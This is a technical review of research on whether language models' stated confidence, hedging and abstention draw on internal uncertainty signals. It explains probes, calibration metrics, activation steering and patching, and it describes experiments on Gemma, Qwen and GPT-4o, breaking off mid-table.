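# Whether Language Models Use Their Internal Uncertainty When They Hedge, State Confidence or Decline to Answer

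## What it means for a model's words to depend on its internal uncertainty

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). When they answer a factual question wrongly, they seldom express doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge. Yet the numbers a model computes while producing an answer often contain information about whether that answer is right. Researchers in calibration and in interpretability (the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations) want to know whether this information affects what the model writes about its own certainty.

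Suppose a user asks a model what year the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the model answers 1996. The correct year is 1998. The user asks how sure it is, and the model outputs "95%". A researcher then runs a probe on the model's internals. The probe is a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it gives this answer a 40% chance of being right. Did the uncertainty that the probe detected affect the model's stated confidence of 95%?

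A model that says it is 95% confident might give that number for almost every answer, regardless of its internal doubt, or it might have said 99% without the doubt. The transcript and the probe reading would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the doubt inside the model, hold the question and answer fixed, and see whether the stated confidence changes.

Whether a model's stated confidence depends on its internal uncertainty matters to anyone who acts on that confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, give the example of a physician who reads that a model is "95% confident" in a diagnosis that it gets right only 40% of the time. If internal uncertainty already affects the stated confidence, developers can try to strengthen that effect. Otherwise they have to create it, or measure the uncertainty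 some other way.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

$$h^{(\ell+1)}_t = h^{(\ell)}_t + a^{(\ell)}_t + m^{(\ell)}_t$$

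Here $h^{(\ell)}_t$ is the vector at token position $t$ on entry to layer $\ell$. The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which gather information from other positions, and $m$ comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and call its value at one layer and position a hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model turns into probabilities for the next token.

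Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions. The post-answer position is the first token after the model's answer, often a line break. The hidden state there can reflect the question and the answer, but not a confidence question that comes later in the text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) build their experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* around this fact, since any evaluation of the answer at this position must have happened before the request for a rating.

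### Measures of internal uncertainty

An internal confidence signal is any information in the hidden states about how likely the model's answer is to be correct. Researchers estimate it in three main ways.

Log-probability confidence is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its chosen answer. Raw probabilities tend to run too high, so researchers usually rescale them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that one adjustable number, the temperature $T$, does the job about as well as far more elaborate corrections. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ possible answers, the rescaled confidence is

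$$\hat{q} = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the four options of a multiple-choice question have logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, the top option gets a probability of 0.83 at $T = 1$ and 0.58 at $T = 2$. The same option has the highest probability at either temperature, so rescaling changes how confident the model appears but not its accuracy. Researchers choose $T$ on held-out questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) set aside 1,000 questions and picked the temperature that brought confidence closest to accuracy on them.

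Free text complicates matters, because a model can spread its probability over many phrasings of one answer. "1996" and "It launched in 1996" compete for probability even though they agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring how widely the answers spread over different meanings. They sample several answers to the same question (ten, in most of their tests), group together answers that logically imply each other, and compute the entropy of the groups:

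$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of probability that falls in group $c$. In the simplest version, $p(c)$ is just the fraction of samples in the group. Suppose the BSkyB question yields 1996 six times, 1998 three times and 1999 once. Then

$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

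The grouping step can go wrong. In Farquhar and colleagues' BSkyB example, the algorithm treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer from the model Llama 2 Chat 70B as doubtful. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently. If the training data had the wrong year and all ten samples repeat it, the entropy is zero.

A probe works on the hidden states directly. In its usual form it computes

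$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $h$ is a hidden state and a researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on questions with known answers. Miao and Ungar fit theirs on hidden states from prompts that asked only for an answer and made no mention of confidence. Their target was the fraction of 50 sampled answers that were right, so that the probe learned a graded accuracy instead of a bare right or wrong. Probes have a known weakness, which is that they lean on the questions they learned from. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on final hidden states and saw its performance drop when the test questions came from a different dataset. The other two measures need no such training on labelled answers, but they stand further from the hidden states, since researchers compute them from the model's output probabilities or from the samples. *The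 Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) sets the two kinds of measure against each other, with a probe on one side and six signals from the output probabilities on the other.

### Stated confidence, hedging and abstention

Stated confidence is the number or category a model gives when asked how sure it is. Usually, the model answers a question and then rates its answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ask factual questions and have the model rate each answer with an integer from 0 to 99. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues instead offer ten ordered categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

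Hedging is wording inside an ordinary answer that signals doubt. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define its strength through the listener:

$$VU = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

where $P$ is the claim, $U$ the wording, $C$ the question, and the probability is the one that a listener would attach to the claim after reading the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth" as an answer to the question of which city is England's 29th largest. In practice a second language model does the scoring.

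Abstention means declining to answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, distinguish three reasons for it. The question may be ambiguous, as with "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which fits more than one film. The model may lack the knowledge, as when a question is about a novel that does not exist. Or the request may be harmful. Only lack of knowledge bears directly on uncertainty about an answer, since a model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may still know how to do it. Here, "abstention" on its own therefore means declining for lack of knowledge, and "refusal" means declining a harmful request.

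There is evidence that hedging, stated confidence and declining to answer need not change together. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports an intervention that increased hedging and turned some wrong answers into "I don't know" but left the model's numerical confidence rating unchanged. The model had already put almost all its probability on the highest rating, so the intervention had little room to change it. An experiment on one behaviour is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about the others.

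### Calibration error and AUROC

A confidence signal is calibrated when its values match the frequency of correct answers, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. Guo and colleagues write this expected calibration error as

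$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and the value is 1 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

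Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, with a stated confidence and a probe output for each.

| Signal | Value | Answers with that value | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | 8 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 85% | 2 | 1 |
| Probe output | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Probe output | 40% | 5 | 2 |

The calibration error of the stated confidence is $0.8 \times |0.625 - 0.95| + 0.2 \times |0.5 - 0.85| = 0.33$. The probe's error is zero, since 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right, as are 40% of those it scores at 40%.

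AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs, and counts each tie as half. The stated confidence is higher for the right answer in 5 pairs, tied in 16 and higher for the wrong one in 3, so its AUROC is $(5 + 8)/24 \approx 0.54$, barely better than guessing. The probe ranks the right answer higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so its AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 \approx 0.71$.

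If every stated confidence is replaced with 60%, the calibration error drops to zero, because six of the ten answers are right, and the AUROC drops to 0.5, because every answer now has the same rating. Lowering all of a model's ratings can therefore fix its calibration error without tying the ratings to the particular question. Such a change doesn't raise AUROC, so AUROC is the better measure of whether a model's words follow an internal signal.

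In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedges were so rare that the AUROC for predicting errors from hedging was only 0.56.

### Directions, steering, patching and ablation

A probe reads a hidden state and leaves it alone. To test for an effect on the words, a researcher has to alter the state while the model runs, and for that needs to know which part of it to alter. A common working assumption is that a property such as confidence corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, a vector along which the property increases. The standard way to find one takes two sets of inputs, $D^+$ with the property and $D^-$ without it, and subtracts the average hidden states:

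$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets. If the confident examples are all about geography and the doubtful ones all about chemistry, the direction will partly encode the subject. Itai and colleagues guard against this with matched pairs that share a template and differ in a single slot, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" paired with the same question about an invented title. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues use only questions that the model got right, so that the high-confidence and low-confidence sets do not also differ in accuracy, and they balance which option the model chose.

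Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at a chosen layer, and one form of ablation removes the direction altogether:

$$\text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha\hat{v} \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

In two dimensions, with $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{v} = (1, 0)$, steering at strength $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$ and removal gives $(0, 4)$. Both leave the component at right angles to $\hat{v}$ unchanged. Too large an $\alpha$ ruins the text, and Itai and colleagues had to leave out the early layers for that reason. Steering with a random vector of the same length tests whether any push of that size would have had the same effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies the same check to removal. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most of the behaviour under study, while removing a random one left it unchanged.

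Cruder forms of ablation overwrite a whole component's output with zeros or, more often, with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the average because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

Patching replaces a hidden state with the state from another run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one state with the saved one, and checks whether the output moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this over layers and positions locates where the model represents the landmark. To study confidence, Zhao and colleagues use two prompts with the same question that are identical except that one contains the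 model's own wrong answer and the other contains the true answer, so a difference in the confidence rating can only come from the answer.

Copying a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, when either of two components could produce the behaviour alone, knocking out one of them changes nothing, even though the model was using it.

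### Decoding, control and reliance

With these tools an experimenter can support three claims of increasing strength, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The weakest is decoding, which means that the hidden states contain the signal. A probe shows this if it predicts correctness on questions it wasn't trained on. In the BSkyB case, this is the 40% reading. But the researcher trains the probe's weights, and the model itself may have no mechanism that combines its hidden numbers in the same way, much as a doctor can recognize an illness from a patient's skin without the patient being aware of it.

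An internal uncertainty signal controls a model's words if changing the signal changes the words. Suppose adding a vector for doubt lowers the model's stated confidence from 95% to 60%, while adding a random vector has no effect. This shows that the doubt direction can causally affect the rating, but not that the rating normally depends on it. The added vector may have acted on components that produce high or low numbers and usually respond to some other feature of the question, or it may have pushed the hidden state to a value that never occurs without intervention.

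The original question is about reliance, which means that in ordinary use, with nobody intervening, differences in the signal from one question to the next produce differences in what the model writes. Evidence for reliance has to involve the signal at its natural size. If the model relies on the signal, removing the doubt that was present after the answer "1996" should raise the 95%, perhaps to 99%. Removing it across many questions should make the ratings stop following the original signal, which is a stricter test than a shift in their average. Researchers dispute how far steering and ablation can establish reliance.

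Nearly all such experiments use open-weight models, because the methods require access to hidden states. Most of these models have 7 to 31 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the much larger commercial systems.

Researchers disagree about what makes a model hedge, state a level of confidence or decline to answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues hold that a model evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result and later uses it to state its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues argue that internal confidence also determines whether a model abstains, whereas Ferrando and colleagues trace abstention to whether the model recognises the person or thing the question is about. Ji and colleagues hold that hedging is controlled separately and is only loosely tied to the model's uncertainty. Miao and Ungar similarly argue that numerical confidence is separate from what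 the model knows, and Zhao and colleagues trace inflated confidence ratings to a small set of model components. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be true.

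## The view that stated confidence is read from an internal evaluation of the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues trace stated confidence to an evaluation that the model stores at the post-answer position. If they are right, the model's 95% in the BSkyB example was a report, perhaps a poor one, of an evaluation it had made before the user asked how confident it was. All six authors work at Google DeepMind, which developed Gemma 3 27B, the open-weight model used in most of their experiments.

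### Computed on request or stored in advance

The rival, just-in-time hypothesis is that the model evaluates its answer only when asked for its confidence. On this account, it gathers information about the question and the answer at the end of the prompt and computes a rating there. On the cached-retrieval account, the model has already stored an evaluation at the post-answer position and only retrieves it at the end of the prompt.

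The model's state at the post-answer position cannot reflect later text, so finding an evaluation there that affects the rating would favour cached retrieval. The effects should also appear in earlier layers at this position than at the end of the prompt, because the model has to store the evaluation before retrieving it.

To test this, the researchers had Gemma answer questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, without giving any reasoning. They pasted each answer into a new prompt under its question, followed by a line break, instructions listing ten confidence categories, and "Confidence:". The line break is the post-answer position, and the model outputs its rating right after the colon. Every category name starts with a different token, so the first token is enough to identify the rating. Gemma got 77.4% of 7,858 questions right, and its ratings had a calibration error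 of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to check that none of the answers contained a hedge, since otherwise a direction for confidence might have been a direction for hedging.

They defend pasting in the answer by arguing that a transformer's state depends only on the text before it, so a pasted answer produces the same state as a generated one. This holds only if the text before the answer is also the same. The rating prompt begins with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, and this statement might itself cause the model to evaluate the answer. The experiments therefore show that an evaluation happens before the request for a rating, but we can only infer that the same happens in an ordinary conversation.

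### Steering, patching and ablation at the post-answer position

For the steering experiment, the researchers took 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", all of which it had answered correctly, and computed the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. They scaled this direction to 3% of the length of a typical hidden state and added 2 or 5 times the result to Gemma's hidden states. The average stated confidence over 200 test questions was 0.55 without steering. Steering at the post-answer position raised or lowered it depending on the sign of the added direction, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. Steering at the final colon had its largest effects at layers 30 to 35.

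Steering had no effect at the first token of the answer or at the token immediately after the post-answer position, which was the main control. It worked at the last token of the answer, but the researchers set that result aside because that token is part of the answer, so steering it may change what the answer says as well as any evaluation of it.

They then asked whether the post-answer state is sufficient to produce a rating. They took 200 questions with high ratings and replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer) with averages from other questions. Gemma could no longer tell what the answer was, and its rating fell to the lowest category. Next they restored the original state at one position and one layer, and measured how much of the rating came back:

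$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $M$ is the stated confidence in each run. At layer 25, restoring the post-answer state recovered 24.3% of the confidence, and restoring the next token's state recovered −1.4%, which is effectively nothing. If the corruption had cut a rating from 0.85 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would bring it back to about 0.24. Restoring the final colon at late layers recovered nearly everything, but this is unsurprising, because the model converts that state directly into its output.

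To test whether the post-answer state is also necessary, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues left the answer intact and overwrote the state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This only partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Overwriting the control token had no effect. They attribute the partial disruption to overwriting one layer at a time, which left other layers able to carry the information, and to other routes through the network that might make up for the loss. They call cached retrieval the dominant pathway but allow that others contribute. Recovering a quarter of the confidence is good evidence that the pathway exists, but it doesn't establish that it is the dominant one.

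The researchers also checked whether their interventions pushed Gemma into states that never occur naturally. They measured the cosine similarity between altered and unaltered states (1 means that two vectors point the same way) and compared it with the similarity between states from different questions, which mostly lay between 0.998 and 1. Steering at strength 2 stayed in that range. At strength 5 the similarity fell to between 0.992 and 0.994, below that range, although the paper describes all the interventions as within the natural distribution. The control position provides better support for the results, because steering there shifted the state by about the same amount without changing the ratings. A large shift is therefore not enough by itself to change them.

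### Swapping states between questions

The post-answer state could also contain a summary of what the answer says, in which case interfering with it would change the rating even if no evaluation were stored there. To rule this out, the researchers ran Gemma on a question it rated highly and, without changing the prompt text, replaced its post-answer state with the state from a question it had given a low rating. They also did the reverse.

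Inserting a state from any other question might disrupt the model's output, so the experiment also included swaps between two questions with high ratings and between two with low ratings. The paired questions were matched for length. Each condition used 400 swaps, but only 221 low-confidence questions were available, so some were reused.

Swapping in a state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, and swapping in one from a high-confidence question raised it, in both cases by more than same-confidence swaps did. The effect peaked at layer 26, and swaps at the control token produced no such shift. The donor question was on a different subject, so the swap transferred a tendency towards a high or low rating rather than information about the answer Gemma was rating.

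The swap does not rule out that the donor state encodes how hard its question was, and a model could lower its rating for hard questions without evaluating the answer it gave. The attention experiments bear on this because they test whether the post-answer position takes its information from the answer.

### Tracing the route from the answer to the rating

Setting the attention weight between two positions to zero cuts the direct connection between them. The researchers did this in windows of 12 consecutive layers, using a short prompt that asked for a rating as a single digit from 0 to 9.

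Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, the same share as cutting it off from the control token. The just-in-time account implies a much larger effect, because information would have to reach the colon directly from the answer. Cutting the colon off from the post-answer position changed about 21% of ratings, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Cutting the post-answer position off from the answer tokens changed about 20%, with the peak at layers 22 to 28. The information thus appears to move from the answer to the post-answer position and then, some layers later, to the colon. The effect is modest, since losing the direct link to the stored state changed roughly one rating in ten beyond the 10% that the control produced.

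With the original long prompt, cutting the same link between the colon and the post-answer position had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information took an indirect route, because the long prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions in between, and the stored evaluation could pass through any of them. To test this, they cut every later token off from the post-answer position or from the answer, then reopened one connection at a time.

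| Connection that the researchers cut in the long prompt | Share of ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon to the control token | about 10% |
| All later tokens to the post-answer position | 20% |
| All later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the post-answer position can still read it | 20% |
| All later tokens to every answer token | 70% |
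| The same, but the post-answer position can still read them | 40% |

Letting only the post-answer position read the answer restored many of the ratings, so that position does collect information from the answer and pass it on. But 40% of ratings still changed, so some of the information must reach the rating through other tokens. In the long prompt, these include instruction tokens that come after the request for a rating. The model could be doing some evaluation there in response to the request, since the experiments rule this out only at the colon.

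### How much the stored state adds to the log-probabilities

The stored evaluation might still be nothing more than a copy of the probabilities with which Gemma chose its answer. To check, the researchers predicted the stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token. They then added the post-answer state to the prediction and measured the gain:

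$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-prob}}$$

In regressions tested on held-out questions, the six summaries together explained 10.0% of the variation in ratings ($R^2$), and the post-answer state at layer 40 explained a further 38%. Gemma's stated confidence is therefore mostly not a readout of how probable the answer's tokens were.

The 38% measures decodable information, some of which may play no part in the rating. The gain peaked at layer 40, whereas patching and ablation at the same position had their largest effects around layer 25. Probes could also decode confidence from the control token, where no intervention had any effect. Any information that the post-answer state adds to the ratings does not make them a better guide to accuracy than the log-probabilities. The mean log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.71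 for Gemma's own ratings.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists and neuroscientists have a similar dispute about people. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe a person who watches moving dots and has to say whether they drift left or right. The person acts on an internal reading $X_{act}$, a noisy sample of the true direction, and bases their confidence on a reading $X_{conf}$. In a first-order model the two readings are identical. If the true direction is $-1$ (left) or $+1$ (right) and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then Bayes' rule gives

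$$P(\text{right} \mid X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2X}}$$

A person with a reading of 0.5 chooses right with a confidence of 0.73. Their confidence can never drop below 0.5, because any reading that favoured left would have made them choose left. A first-order decider therefore cannot conclude that it has just made a mistake, although people often do.

In a second-order model, $X_{conf}$ is a separate reading that correlates imperfectly with $X_{act}$, and the person uses it to judge their own decision much as they would judge someone else's. The two readings can disagree, so confidence can fall below 0.5. The action also counts as evidence. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, an $X_{conf}$ of exactly zero, which favours neither direction, still gives a confidence of about 0.7 because the person knows their decisions are fairly reliable.

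On a first-order account, a language model's stated confidence is a readout of the signals that selected the answer's tokens. The researchers tested this at the last token before the answer, because Gemma converts its state there directly into the probabilities for the answer's first word, so a first-order rating should depend on that state. Steering, patching and ablation at this token all left the stated confidence unchanged, while the same interventions at the post-answer position had substantial effects on the same questions. A probe at the pre-answer token explained about 20% of the variation in ratings, against about 75% at the post-answer position. (The 75% is higher than the figures in the log-probability analysis because the researchers tuned the regression differently.) The ratings therefore seem to make little use of the evidence Gemma has when it chooses the answer.

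This null result may depend on the kind of question. In multiple-choice tests, where Gemma can compare the options before it answers, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that the state at the pre-answer token explained up to 39% of the variation in stated confidence.

Even taken at face value, the result does not establish a second-order model in the full sense. Fleming and Daw also describe a postdecisional model, in which the person keeps collecting evidence after choosing and adds it to the original reading. Suppose the original reading is 0.5 and a new reading of $-1$ arrives after the choice. The total is $-0.5$, the probability of being right drops to 0.27, and the person realises they were probably wrong. Postdecisional evidence can therefore also let people detect their errors, and an evaluation at the post-answer position might just be more evidence of the same sort. The two models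 differ in whether the person's own action affects their confidence. Testing this would take a different experiment, such as one comparing the ratings people give before and after they respond.

### Smaller models, other questions and longer reasoning

The answers in the main experiments were a few tokens long, and the instructions forbade reasoning. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues reply that developers often use models this way, for instance to grade answers cheaply, and that even a reasoning model must rely on internal signals when it decides to backtrack. They also repeated the experiments in other settings.

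The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with effects at the post-answer position and the final colon but not at the control token. Steering worked less well than in Gemma, perhaps partly because Qwen seldom used the ends of the scale, so the researchers had to build their contrast from answers rated "Likely" and "Unlikely". In Gemma, the pattern also held with ratings from 0 to 100, on BigMath's mathematics questions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On MMLU, where Gemma gave mostly high ratings, the swaps worked mainly in one direction, with high-confidence states raising low ratings.

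Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI, is a harder test because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. About 92% of its ratings were "Almost certain". When the researchers corrupted the question, reasoning and answer together, restoring the post-answer state brought back a substantial part of the confidence. Swaps also shifted the ratings, again mostly upwards. However, overwriting the post-answer state with its average had no more effect than overwriting the control token.

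The researchers attribute this to redundancy. Using probes, they found that information about the coming rating built up during the reasoning and was about as strong at the last reasoning token as at the post-answer position, so at the colon the model could read it from the reasoning instead. That is plausible, but it means the Magistral experiments show only that the stored state can control the rating, not that the rating depends on it.

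The researchers also kept the wording of each prompt fixed, so they did not test whether asking Gemma to sound confident or uncertain changes the stored evaluation or only how the model expresses it.

### Detecting and correcting errors

If a model stores an evaluation of its answer, it might use that evaluation to notice mistakes as well as to rate its confidence. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, it saw each question with its own answer and had to output Y or N for whether the answer was correct. Finally, it gave a second answer. The new prompt began with the question, without the opening line about an earlier answer, but it did label the answer as the model's own.

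Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second. On the questions where the researchers substituted other answers, Gemma accepted 59% of its own errors, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 2% of answers taken from an unrelated field. One would expect a model to find its own errors harder to spot, since they are the answers it found most likely.

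Stated confidence predicted the Y or N much better than log-probabilities did. Log-probabilities alone had an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.83. Among wrong answers, log-probabilities were no better than guessing, while stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.7.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues conclude that a first-order account fails, because a model that always picks its most probable answer has no basis for doubting it. That argument is too strong, because it relies on the chosen answer having a probability of at least 0.5, which is guaranteed only when there are two options. When there are many possible answers, the model may give the best one a probability of only 0.2, which is already a reason to think it wrong. The better evidence against a first-order account is that, among wrong answers, log-probabilities did not separate the errors Gemma caught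 from those it missed, though in principle they could have.

A probe on the post-answer state predicted the Y or N better still, with an AUROC of 0.99 overall. Among wrong answers its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence and log-probabilities together. The post-answer state comes before the instruction to check the answer, so most of what determined the verdict was already present by then. The probe also picked up more than the difficulty of the question. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question to estimate how reliably Gemma could retrieve the right one. Adding the post-answer state to a predictor that already used this estimate, stated confidence, log-probabilities and the verdict raised the AUROC for predicting whether Gemma would change its answer from 0.92 to 0.96. This also makes it less likely that the states in the swap experiment carried only the difficulty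 of their questions.

The evidence that the state also encodes whether Gemma can fix an error is weaker. Of the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third became right. Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the Y or N verdict predicted which ones, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.61. On GPT-4o's wrong answers, its AUROC was above 0.8, but Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly by itself, so the probe may have been detecting only that Gemma knew the answer.

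For the causal test, the researchers measured error detection with $d'$, which is 0 when a model confirms right and wrong answers equally often and grows as it separates them. Corrupting the answer tokens cut Gemma's $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the post-answer state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss, compared with 24% in the rating experiment, while restoring the next token had no effect.

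Overwriting the post-answer state alone had no effect at any layer. Overwriting the last answer token severely impaired error detection in the early and middle layers, and overwriting both impaired it further. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 after overwriting only the last answer token and 0.31 after overwriting both. The researchers infer that the two positions carry the same evaluation, so either can compensate for the loss of the other. The results are consistent with this, but the last answer token contains the answer as well as any evaluation of it, so it is hard to tell how much of the impairment comes from losing each. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same result. Restoring the post-answer state recovered about 70% of the lost error detection, and overwriting it alone had no effect.

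The researchers repeated the test with MNLI, in which a model says whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the cases labelled "neither", because Gemma almost never doubted its answers to the others. Stated confidence hardly predicted the Y or N, with an AUROC of 0.53, but a probe on the post-answer state reached 0.87. A probe trained on MNLI also worked on the trivia questions, at 0.93, while one trained on trivia reached only 0.59 on MNLI. The two probes found nearly unrelated directions, so the internal evaluation took a somewhat different form in the two tasks, and a monitor built from one kind of question may fail on another.

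The post-answer state also tracks the model's judgment of its answer more closely than it tracks whether the answer is right. The trivia probe's output had a correlation of 0.60 with stated confidence and 0.46 with correctness. Some of that gap arises because the researchers trained the probe to predict the model's judgment. But Kumaran similarly reports that the post-answer state encodes whether the model will later commit to its answer or abstain.

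## The view that internal confidence decides whether a model abstains

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues argue that models abstain when their internal confidence in an answer falls below a threshold. On this view, a model asked about BSkyB would answer "1996" if it were confident enough in that year and would otherwise abstain. The researchers tested this in four phases. They measured the models' confidence when the models had to answer, checked whether it predicted abstention when the models could decline, altered it by steering, and told the models what threshold to use.

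### Comparing confidence with a threshold

The proposed decision has two stages. The model forms a confidence $C$ in its preferred answer, then compares it with a threshold $T$ and abstains with probability

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - C}{\tau}\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the same logistic function that a probe uses, and $\tau$, the policy temperature, sets how sharply the model switches between abstaining and answering. $T$ is a threshold here, not the temperature that rescales log-probabilities. When $C$ equals $T$, the model is equally likely to abstain or answer, so the researchers call $T$ the indifference point.

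For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they estimate an indifference point of about 77% and a policy temperature of 20 percentage points. If GPT-4o has 60% confidence in its answer, then $(0.77 - 0.60)/0.20 = 0.85$ and $\sigma(0.85) = 0.70$, so it abstains 70% of the time. At 40% confidence it abstains 86% of the time, and at 95% it still abstains 29%.

These estimates come from a logistic regression of the form $\sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C)$, in which $\tau = 1/|\beta_C|$ and the threshold is $T = -\beta_0/\beta_C$. The paper attributes the 77% threshold to a regression on confidence alone, but the coefficients it lists for that regression, 2.746 and −4.871, give a threshold of 56%. Only the regression that also includes the rival predictors gives about 77%. With a threshold of 56%, GPT-4o would abstain on a 60%-confidence answer 46% of the time instead of 70%. The slope matters more to the argument than the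 threshold does, and it is similar in both regressions.

The researchers use the two stages to describe what the model computes and make no claim about which parts of the network carry them out.

### Predicting abstention from confidence

The researchers turned 1,000 difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset into multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones of decreasing plausibility. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its wrong options are Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

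In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options, and the researchers recorded the log-probability confidence in the chosen one. The prompt did not mention abstention, so the possibility of abstaining could not have influenced this measure. In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option. The researchers warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. They told the models to choose 5 if they saw no clearly correct answer, since it was "better to be safe than sorry".

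The four models tested in both phases were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The evidence on prediction therefore covers much larger models than most of the internal experiments do.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstention rate | Accuracy on the questions it answered | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
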